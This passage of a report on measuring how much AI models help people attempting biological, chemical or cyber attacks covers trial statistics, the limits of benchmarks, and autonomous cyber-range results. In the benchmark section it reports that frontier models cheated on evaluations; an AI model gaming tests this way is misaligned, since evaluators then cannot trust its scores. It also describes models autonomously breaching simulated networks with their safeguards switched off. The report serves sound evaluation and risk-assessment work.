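Older industries handle this differently. According to Ziosi and colleagues, American aviation sets an absolute limit of one in a billion per flight hour on the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing. European transport regulation instead requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Because this rule allows no increase in risk, small increases don't compound from one system to the next.

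Developers still have a reasonable argument for using a current baseline, since attributing the entire rise since 2020 to a new model would misrepresent what its release changes. But a current baseline only measures the effect of a single release, so a government can't use it to tell whether actors have become more capable overall or whether it needs stronger defences. A developer can show both the effect of a release and the overall rise by reporting uplift over what is available now and uplift over a fixed starting point, such as internet search in a stated year. The second figure will be rough, because nobody can rerun an old control group under old conditions, but a rough figure would still show a rise of two and a half times.

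### How many participants a study needs

In any experiment with people, one group may by chance include more talented participants or more people having a good day. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means that a study of a model that makes no difference has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting an effect.

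For two groups of equal size, an approximate formula for the number of people in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a rise in success from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group. Small effects require larger groups because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes fewer than 50 people per group.

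Most studies have far fewer than 430 participants per group. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the people who ran them, and the median study had 110 participants in total. With 55 people in each of two groups, a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% means about three successes in one group and five or six in the other. A study of that size has roughly a one in six chance of detecting the difference.

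The formula also explains why a moving baseline is so hard to notice. In the example above, the first release raised the actor's chance from 2% to 2.4%. A study would need around 21,000 people in each group to detect that rise, and no developer is going to recruit that many. Detecting the full rise from 2% to 5% would take just under 600 per group.

Methodologists disagree about which error to guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for novel claims, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Either rule raises the requirement in the 5% to 10% example to more than 700 people per group. If a team can recruit only 430 per group, moving from the 5% level to the 0.5% level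 cuts its chance of detecting a real doubling from 80% to about 50%. Vaccaro and colleagues' priority seems right for a rule-out, since a strict significance level makes a null result more likely. The stricter standard does less harm if researchers also follow the advice in *Principles and Guidelines* to grade evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong, so that they still report weak signs of danger.

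A team tested its own laboratory protocol on volunteers and concluded, in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies, and that researchers should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. The team argued that regulators and designers are not currently making go/no-go decisions that need a single answer. Detailed observation is the better way to learn why a model helps, and a significance test on a handful of volunteers is close to worthless. But developers with capability thresholds do make go/no-go decisions, and a description of twelve people at work can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

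### "No significant difference" and "no uplift"

If three of 55 people succeed without the model and six of 55 succeed with it, the difference is not statistically significant. But the success rate doubled in this sample, and the confidence interval runs from about 5 percentage points worse with the model to 16 points better. The data are compatible with a useless model and with a very helpful one. If a developer reported no significant uplift, a reader might wrongly conclude that there was none. In one Anthropic evaluation that Vaccaro and colleagues list, participants with the model scored 1.7 times as high as the control group, but the difference wasn't significant.

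To support a claim of no meaningful uplift, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance how large an effect would matter, say five percentage points, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this whenever a result isn't statistically significant. The imaginary study fails the test by a wide margin, because its data don't rule out an increase of 16 points.

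The opposite mistake is to treat every significant result as important. With 5,000 people in each group, a rise from 5% to 6% would be statistically significant. Whether it is material, meaning large enough to matter, depends on the threat model, especially on how many people are likely to try and whether this step was holding them back. Researchers therefore need to decide what counts as material before they see the results, so that the results don't influence their choice.

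### What the average leaves out

Suppose experts consider a written plan workable if it scores at least 80 out of 100, and 100 people working without the model each score 20. With the model, 95 people still score 20, but five score 90. The average rises by only 3.5 points, while the number of people with a workable plan rises from none to five.

Average results are less informative about misuse than about most other subjects. A company that wants to know whether AI speeds up its staff cares about the average employee, but decisions about severe harm often depend on rare or hostile behaviour, as Paskov and colleagues point out. Researchers can account for this by counting how many people in each group reach the workable level, or by comparing the top tenth of each group. They should choose the measure beforehand. Every group has a top performer, so one impressive result proves little unless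 researchers examine the best person in the control group equally carefully.

Checking whether the model helps some kinds of people more than others takes a larger study. If the effect differs between two halves of the sample by as much as the average effect, detecting that difference requires about four times as many participants as detecting the average effect. Few existing studies are close to that size, so their subgroup findings are mostly useful as ideas for later studies.

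### Participants, time and experience with AI

Researchers can't recruit the malicious actors they are worried about, so they use students, professionals or other substitutes whose motives and circumstances differ. Even experts may be too expensive. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had used law students to study legal work because practising lawyers cost too much. Pay also matters because unmotivated volunteers are poor substitutes for people determined to succeed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* states that proper incentives may change participants' performance dramatically.

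A study's time limit can raise or lower the uplift it measures. If a model mainly makes people faster, a study that stops after a day may find large uplift, while one that runs for a month may find none because the control group catches up. If the task is too long for the time allowed, everyone fails and the measured uplift is zero, however good the model is. The limit should therefore be based on how much time the actor in the threat model would have, not on the laboratory's schedule.

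Participants' previous experience with AI also complicates the measurement of uplift. One interviewee, who worked at an AI company, expected little uplift for a novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can measure experience when they recruit, balance it between the groups, or train everyone first. The best choice depends on the research question. A study of untrained users estimates what people can do with the model now. A developer deciding on a release also needs to know what people could do after several years of practice. Another interviewee complained that studies often confuse the two.

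The conditions may also change during the study. One team noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, apparently after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Participants in the control group may use AI at home, and rewards for success give them more reason to do so. If the true success rates are 10% without the model and 30% with it, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it, the control group's rate rises to 15% and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15. Some researchers offer an amnesty afterwards so that participants can admit to using AI and the team can exclude their data.

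Paskov and colleagues conducted their interviews in July and August 2025. Fourteen of the 16 experts worked at American institutions, and only one worked for an AI company, so developers may meet different problems in their own unpublished studies. The same team's RAND report, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), also draws on 16 practitioner interviews and should not count as independent confirmation.

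## What studies of people using AI models have found

The best-known early uplift studies date from 2024. RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with an AI model as well, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI made a similar comparison using GPT-4, with 50 experts and 50 students, and found at most a mild improvement, which was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) summarises both studies alongside its own, much larger study.

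The participants in 2024 only had to write plans. Researchers have since measured whether novices could do the work in a laboratory.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI models. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges.

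Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method, pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and do the work without help. The five tasks used harmless materials and together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure of success was completing the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

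Four of the 77 participants with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show whether the models helped. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models that cut the success rate by three quarters and with models that more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% would succeed without models and 40% with them. At the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

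The results for single tasks are more favourable to the models. Participants with models succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, with the clearest gap in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. If the models made no difference, a gap that large in their favour would occur about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. This comparison deserves less weight because leaving out people who stopped attending can upset the balance that random assignment created. The team also did not adjust for testing several tasks.

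Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues ran a further analysis after the trial, pooling the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to models made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also split four of the tasks into smaller steps and found that the group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. Small gains on single tasks could multiply along a threat chain, but the same analysis put the gain for the three central tasks at only 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Hong and colleagues conclude that the average gain was probably modest and unlikely to exceed 2.6 times. That seems fair for these novices and models, although the estimate depends on a statistical model the team chose after the trial.

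The participants' chat logs and surveys help explain the result. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants with models therefore ordered their first materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without models became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

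The trial removed obstacles that a real actor would face. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop AI models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design.

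*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a U.S. government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent three days trying to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with the model completed all three days at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about one time in four. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without. When the team tested the samples, it found the protein in those from three people with the model and two without.

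The Los Alamos team also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups and may have hidden part of the model's effect. The study's observations are more useful than its totals. In early trials with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to solve that problem, but participants complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down.

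### Questions and computer tasks

Models from the same period made a much larger difference when the work was done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants with non-scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program. Each typically did one longer computer task, with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

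In a study by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy was just over 17% for novices with models and about 5% for novices with only the internet, a ratio of roughly 3.4. The paper says the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but it labels that interval as the interval for an odds ratio. The gain is still large, and the interval is well above 1.

On a test of practical virology, novices scored 28% with AI models and 5% without them, while experts scored 22%. Novices with models also beat experts on two of the three other tests that had expert scores. The experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison probably overstates how well the novices did relative to the experts.

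The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25% and the best model alone scored 49%, a synergy ratio of about 0.5. The main exception was a broad test of very difficult academic questions, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. That exception is less convincing because a few participants had found some of the questions online, although the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early to limit the effect.

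The models gave no advantage in one of the eight task sets, a virology design problem on which participants scored 53% with models and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that described the underlying method, and they suspect that participants therefore didn't need the models' help to find it. If they are right, much of the uplift in the other task sets may have come from finding the right source. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help, so this task set is weak evidence either way.

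Other features of the study also call for caution about the size of the effect. Ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions. Some participants had experience in evaluating language models or writing prompts, so they may have used the models better than an ordinary novice would. Most of those answering written questions earned an hourly wage with no performance bonus. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave the control group little reason to cheat. It also gave them little reason to persist with a hard question, whereas asking a model takes little effort.

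About 90% of the participants with access to AI models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. The researchers inferred this from what participants wrote, mostly by having AI models classify the text, so the figure reflects a lack of complaints more than a measured failure of the safeguards.

### Writing a laboratory protocol

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols, or step-by-step instructions, for a virology procedure. Those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those using the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

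AISI reports the result as an odds ratio without giving the two groups' success rates, so readers can't work out how many more people succeeded. It scores protocols written by models on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that an essential component is missing, and it has checked some of these protocols in a laboratory. The laboratory checks are good evidence that the written instructions can work, but they don't show whether the non-experts could have followed their own instructions.

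AISI also mentions internal studies in which novices with a model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI gives no figures. More determined participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder, so the model may not have caused their success. Hong and colleagues checked for a link between model use and success on only one task, growing cells, and found none.

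### Amazon's study of attack plans

Amazon's study, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, is the only one of these to cover all four CBRN areas. It tested whether an unreleased model would help non-experts plan a mass-casualty attack. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people and reports 527 usable participants, although the group sizes in the paper add up to 531. In the chemical, biological and radiological parts, participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. The nuclear part had no minimum coursework requirement.

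Each participant wrote a plan for a fictional scenario. One group spent a day planning without the model and returned on a second day to revise the plan with it. Another group planned without the model and did not return. A third group used the model from the start. Everyone working without the model had ordinary internet search.

This design let Gupta and colleagues measure two effects. They measured generative uplift, the benefit of having the model while planning from scratch, by comparing the third group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups. They measured revisionist uplift, the benefit of using the model to improve an existing plan, by comparing the returning group's revised plans with its originals.

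Sixty-seven experts graded the plans. Each plan went to two technical specialists and two specialists in areas such as terrorism or law enforcement, and to more graders if they disagreed too much. The graders scored each stage for accuracy and completeness, and estimated the chances that each stage and the whole plan would succeed. They did not know which plans involved the model, and staff first removed any remarks that would have revealed this.

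The team set its decision rule in advance. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and equal to at least 10% of the measure's range, such as ten percentage points on an estimated probability. Both conditions had to hold for generative uplift and for revisionist uplift, on at least one measure. Separate criteria covered the quality of the model's instruction and the reliability of the plans.

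Experts rated the instruction in the model-assisted plans as expert-level or better in 69% of cases for chemical, 68% for radiological, 26% for nuclear and 19% for biological scenarios. All four areas exceeded the study's 10% limit, but Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only in the radiological area. The chemical and radiological figures are almost identical, so the criterion doesn't predict uplift. The criterion covers only plans written or revised with the model, and people using a search engine may have found equally good instruction.

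The reliability criterion has the same weakness, because a plan written without the model might also have passed. The team compared the experts' estimates for model-assisted plans with the share of known historical plots that led to weapon use or mass casualties. For radiological plans, the average estimated chance of delivery was 23%, against a historical threshold of 7%.

#### Did the radiological finding meet the rule?

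The paper marks the radiological area as having met the rule for material uplift, which requires both generative and revisionist uplift. But its written results report only significant generative uplift there, on technical measures, and it likewise recommends follow-up work on why the model provided generative uplift. Technical experts gave radiological plans written with the model from the start a 28% average chance of delivery, compared with 17% for plans revised with it. Different people wrote the two sets of plans, so these averages don't rule out revisionist uplift, but they aren't particular evidence for it.

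The written account therefore doesn't establish that the finding met the paper's rule. Generative uplift alone would not be "material uplift" as Gupta and colleagues defined the term, but it would still be a reason for concern, and Amazon was right to act on it. An appendix describes the outcome more modestly, as below the threshold overall and slightly above it in the radiological area.

#### What the strict rule can miss

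Requiring both kinds of uplift makes a false alarm less likely, but an actor needs only one of them. Someone who can write a far better plan from scratch with the model is just as dangerous even if the model is poor at revising other plans. Gupta and colleagues found that the two effects can diverge, and in at least one area both were statistically significant but in opposite directions. In the chemical area, revisionist uplift on operational measures came close to the limit but did not count under the rule.

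The rule also makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose each of the two comparisons, tested alone, would have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Correcting for 20 tests lowers that chance to about 41%, and the chance that both comparisons pass is then about 17% if they are independent. The true figure could be higher, because an effect that appears on several measures has several chances to pass. Even so, the rule is more likely to miss a real effect than to raise a false alarm, and a missed effect is the more dangerous error when the aim is to rule an effect out.

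The size requirement is also a problem when success is rare, because a plan with less than a 10% chance of success can't show a ten-point increase. Technical experts gave the model-assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, so the increase would have been only 2.6 percentage points even if the plans written without the model had no chance. The experts' estimates of successful delivery, which averaged 7% for biological plans and 8% for nuclear ones, were also too low to meet the requirement. An analyst estimating expected harm would still care about a rise from 0.5% to 2.6%, for example, since it means about five times as many successes.

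One part of the design has the opposite bias. No group returned for a second day to revise its plans without the model, so the measure of revisionist uplift includes whatever people would have gained from four more hours and a break. A control group that returned with only the internet would have separated the model's effect from the effect of the extra time and the break.

#### Mitigation and retest

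Before wider deployment, Amazon added training data aimed at the kinds of help that had caused concern and updated its content moderation system. Gupta and colleagues say a retest under the same framework confirmed that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. They give no figures or further detail, so readers can't tell how many people took part in the retest, or whether the model had lost the ability to help or had only become more likely to refuse.

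Amazon employees led the study of their own company's model, working with specialists from the firm Nemesys Insights. Amazon therefore took part in setting the thresholds, running the test, making the fix and declaring that the fix had worked. It also published a finding against its own model, with enough detail for others to criticise the rule. Outsiders cannot give the retest much weight until Amazon publishes it in similar detail.

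### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Completing three laboratory tasks | 6.6% without models, 5.2% with them |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | OpenAI's o1 | Producing a protein that a test could detect | 2 of 5 without the model, 3 of 5 with it |
| Zhang and colleagues | Early to mid-2025 | Correct answers and computer work | About 5% without models, over 17% with them |
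| AISI | Frontier models up to 2025 | Writing a feasible protocol | 4.7 times the odds with models |
| Gupta and colleagues | Unreleased model, not named | Large enough improvement in graded plans | Reported in one of four areas |

The age of the models explains some of these differences. RAND's teams used models from summer 2023, and AISI's non-experts could use much better ones. But Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues gave their participants models of about the same generation, and Hong's team found no significant difference on its main measure while Zhang's found a large one. The kind of work participants did must account for much of that gap.

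Participants asked to answer a question or write a protocol can submit what the model wrote. Zhang and colleagues found that the group with models gave longer responses, in the step-by-step style typical of AI text. In laboratory work, participants still have to keep cells alive, notice contamination and work out why an experiment failed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that AI can make information easier for non-experts to access, but that a lack of practical skill remains a significant barrier.

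Results also depend on how researchers count success. If success means completing three hard tasks in a row, a participant who gets much further with a model but fails at the end counts the same as one who never starts. Hong and colleagues saw more progress on intermediate steps than on final completion. In a longer trial, some of that progress might have turned into finished work, or the control group might have caught up.

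These studies also provide little evidence about actors with more training. Both laboratory trials recruited novices, and Amazon excluded experts because it judged that they could already plan an attack. A trained biologist may correct a wrong answer that a novice might not recognise. The review suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and a weak result from undergraduates is not enough to support a threat model about such experts.

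### Newer models and cyber security

Newer models have been released since the Cambridge trial, but few published human trials have used 2026 models, and none of those seems to have been a laboratory trial. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small planning study of its model Beam. Ten novices used a pre-launch version of Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an openly available competitor. Each wrote a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus, and graders checked it for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain.

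The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but with only ten people in each, that is weak reassurance. If the outcome had been simple success or failure, a study of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to about 60%. The comparison also measures only what Beam adds to Kimi K3, so both models could give novices a great deal of help without the study showing it. Reflection acknowledges that the exercise did not test practical skill or access to materials, and is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

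Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, another 2026 model, includes planning trials with PhD-level biologists. Those with model access scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a significant difference. Graders judged none of the plans fully viable. The trials suggest that results for novices may not apply to experts, but they also tested planning, not laboratory work.

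None of the studies described here measures human uplift in cyber security. AISI reports that by late 2025 the best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, but these models worked alone, and there was no comparison of people with and without a model. A developer may still learn more about misuse from such results than from similar ones in biology, because an attack carried out entirely on computers leaves less manual work for the user. If a model can carry out the whole operation, even an unskilled user may gain a lot from it. A human trial would show how much of the model's ability people can use, and how much the model adds to the hacking tools they already have.

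## Why a benchmark score does not measure harm

Readers easily mistake a high benchmark score in biology or hacking for a measure of danger, and at least one developer uses a score in its release rule. Its framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, allows deployment if the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

The argument against using scores this way has three premises:

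- A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that matter.
- Those tasks stand in for some steps of a threat chain, often imperfectly.
- Harm occurs only if somebody tries, completes every step and gets past the defences.

If these claims are true, two models with the same score could pose very different risks, and a model's score could double while the risk hardly changed. How true they are depends on the field. In biology, much of the chain lies outside any benchmark, while in cyber security a single test can now include a long stretch of an attack.

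### A chain of four steps

Suppose an actor has to complete four steps to cause harm. With existing tools, the chances of success at each step are 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Multiplying them gives a 0.001 chance of completing all four. A new model then scores very well on a benchmark of the knowledge needed for the first step, and actors who use it have a 0.8 chance of success at that step. A later model also raises the chance of success at the third step to 0.5. The table assumes 50 attempts a year.

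| Tools | Success rate at each step | Chance per attempt | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools | 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Model that helps with the first step | 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Model that helps with the first and third steps | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 | 64% |

Better performance at the first step alone makes harm four times as likely, so a benchmark that covers only one step can still be useful. But even a model that made the first step certain could only multiply the overall risk by five, because actors already succeed there one time in five. The limit is a factor of two at the second step and ten at the third. The same gain on a benchmark can therefore matter a lot or very little, depending on how hard the step was before. If one step stays impossible for the actor, improvement at the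 other steps does not increase the risk.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at the next. This assumption is often false. Suppose one actor in ten succeeds at each of two steps. If the steps are independent, one in 100 succeeds at both, but if the same skilled tenth succeeds at both, the figure is one in ten. An actor may also be able to repeat a failed step. Ten independent tries at a step with a 0.1 chance give a 65% chance of at least one success, which would raise the last result in the table from 0.02 to about 0.13. Multiplying the rates understates the risk in both cases, but it can also overstate it, for example if a shortcut at one step causes trouble later.

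A model may also change the number of attempts, which a score on a set of biology questions would not show. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, point out that access to a model may make an adversary more confident and so more willing to try. If the model that helps with two steps also doubled the number of attempts to 100, the expected number of successes would rise from one to two.

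### What biology benchmarks test

A model that answers half of a benchmark's questions correctly does not give its users a 50% chance of completing even the step the benchmark is meant to cover. How the score relates to their chance of success depends on how closely the questions resemble the work that step requires.

After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined biorisk evaluation at eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Except for Meta, Epoch AI found no published information on whether the other companies had run such evaluations.

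The three most common benchmarks, all public, differ greatly in how much they resemble laboratory work. Epoch AI thinks the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark often reads like a science quiz, possibly because it was designed for research on making models "unlearn" hazardous information. LAB-Bench has questions on ordinary biology research, and one part tests whether a model can find artificial errors inserted into published protocols. Epoch AI doubts that these resemble the errors people make in practice, and a real actor could look up the correct protocol.

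The third, which Epoch AI considers much more informative, is the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The model has to work out what went wrong in a difficult virology procedure, often from a picture as well as a description. The designers tried to write questions with practical relevance whose answers are not on the internet. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even when they could search the web.

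AI models now score far above that. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists scores of about 30% for a model released in 2024, 38% for one from 2025 and 52% for one from 2026. It lists them alongside results from trials with people, which do not rise in the same way. The trial results go from no significant uplift, to protocol scores 1.97 times as high with the model, to uplift that the developer called "modest". The comparison is loose because the trials used different tasks and participants, and the "no significant uplift" result comes from RAND's study, whose teams used models from 2023. But it shows that nobody could have calculated the trial results from the test scores.

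One likely reason is that the person who writes a test question has already done part of the work by describing the problem and including the relevant details. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details to tell the model, and carry out its advice by hand. In the Cambridge laboratory trial, novices with AI models did no better on the main measure than those without. Excellent written advice can also add little. In Amazon's study, graders rated most of the instruction in the chemical plans as expert-level, but the team found no material uplift.

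#### Practical skill and equipment

People who doubt that AI will lead to biological attacks often point to the need for hands-on skill and well-equipped laboratories. Epoch AI agrees that developers' evaluations barely covered either. But it thinks critics may exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. Many people also already have access to laboratories.

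A benchmark score can be high enough to remove a reason for thinking a model safe without establishing that the model is dangerous. Epoch AI concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had said only that it could no longer clearly rule out the risk, and Epoch AI couldn't rule it out either.

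#### Questions that do not match the threat

Ackerman and his co-authors, most of them at the firm Nemesys Insights, identified five weaknesses in existing biothreat benchmarks. They described three in the first paper of a series and added two in the third, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025).

Ackerman and colleagues mainly object that benchmarks collect large numbers of unrelated questions without tying them to the tasks an adversary has to complete. An average over such questions can make the risk look too low. They give the example of a model that fails 75% of a benchmark's questions on practical know-how, but whose correct answers to the other 25% together provide fairly complete instructions for one weapons-related task. The average can also make the risk look too high. If 10 or 20 questions all depend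 on the same underlying skill, a small improvement in that skill raises the score on all of them and looks like a broad advance.

Benchmarks also rarely distinguish between actors, although a small extremist cell may benefit more from simple answers than a state programme would. A biology benchmark leaves out much of what either would have to do, such as keeping the plan secret, because it isn't biology.

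The two later criticisms concern what a correct answer shows. Most benchmarks measure whether the model is right, but a right answer adds little if a search engine would have given it too. Designers also tend to replace the most dangerous organisms with safer ones. This is sensible, but the amount and kind of published information about the organisms may differ, so a model may perform better or worse on the substitute than on the original. Ackerman and colleagues do not establish which is more common.

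They have a stake in these criticisms because they were presenting their own benchmark. Their design divides broad activities into tasks, then into questions an adversary might ask. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, follows a similar principle. Its tasks should correspond to steps on a path to harm, so that evaluators can use them together to estimate whether a model could complete the entire path. Both designs reduce the mismatch between questions and threat, but they still measure what a model produces. Estimating harm also requires knowing what a person could do with that output.

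### When scores stop being informative

Epoch AI found that two of the three common biology benchmarks were already largely saturated in 2025, with the best models close to full marks. Further improvement in the models, including dangerous improvement, would no longer affect scores on those two benchmarks, so a score near the maximum does not mean that the risk has reached its maximum.

Data contamination also makes scores misleading. If the questions and answers end up in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answers without being able to solve similar problems. Developers can prevent this by keeping the questions private, but then outsiders can't judge what the score means. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard, asks developers to publish at least one example question with its answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes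 a case where an example would have helped. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons in too little detail for readers to tell whether the model had to do more than recall facts.

A test of 33 questions is also imprecise. If a model would answer half of all such questions correctly, its score on a random 33 would usually fall between about 33% and 67%, so a ten-point difference between two models could easily be due to chance.

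Models can also inflate their scores by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that all five frontier models it had evaluated had cheated, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). Cheating may reveal a different dangerous capability, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in, but the score no longer measures the skill the evaluators wanted to test.

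### Simulated network attacks

AISI tests how much of a cyberattack a model can carry out by itself using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to get from a starting point to a stated goal. The model has to complete the steps in one run, so evaluators don't need to multiply success rates measured separately for each step.

The cyber range The Last Ones requires 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The same model succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's separate expert-level hacking tasks. Applying that rate to each of the 32 steps would have predicted less than a one in 20,000 chance of finishing the range. The steps were evidently much easier than the expert-level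 tasks, and only a test of the whole sequence could show how far the model would get.

By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Neither range had active defenders or defensive tools, and neither penalized models for actions that would have set off alarms in a real network. AISI had concluded from its April tests only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

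AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Specialists from the security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run cut short by an unrelated fault. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, but even that rate would be a large improvement on April's results.

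#### What the ranges leave out

The Zero Energy results come much closer to measuring harm than any biology score does, but parts of the chain are still missing. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The range's computers had automated protection, but there was no security team and no AI responding to the attack. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A configuration error placed the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details.

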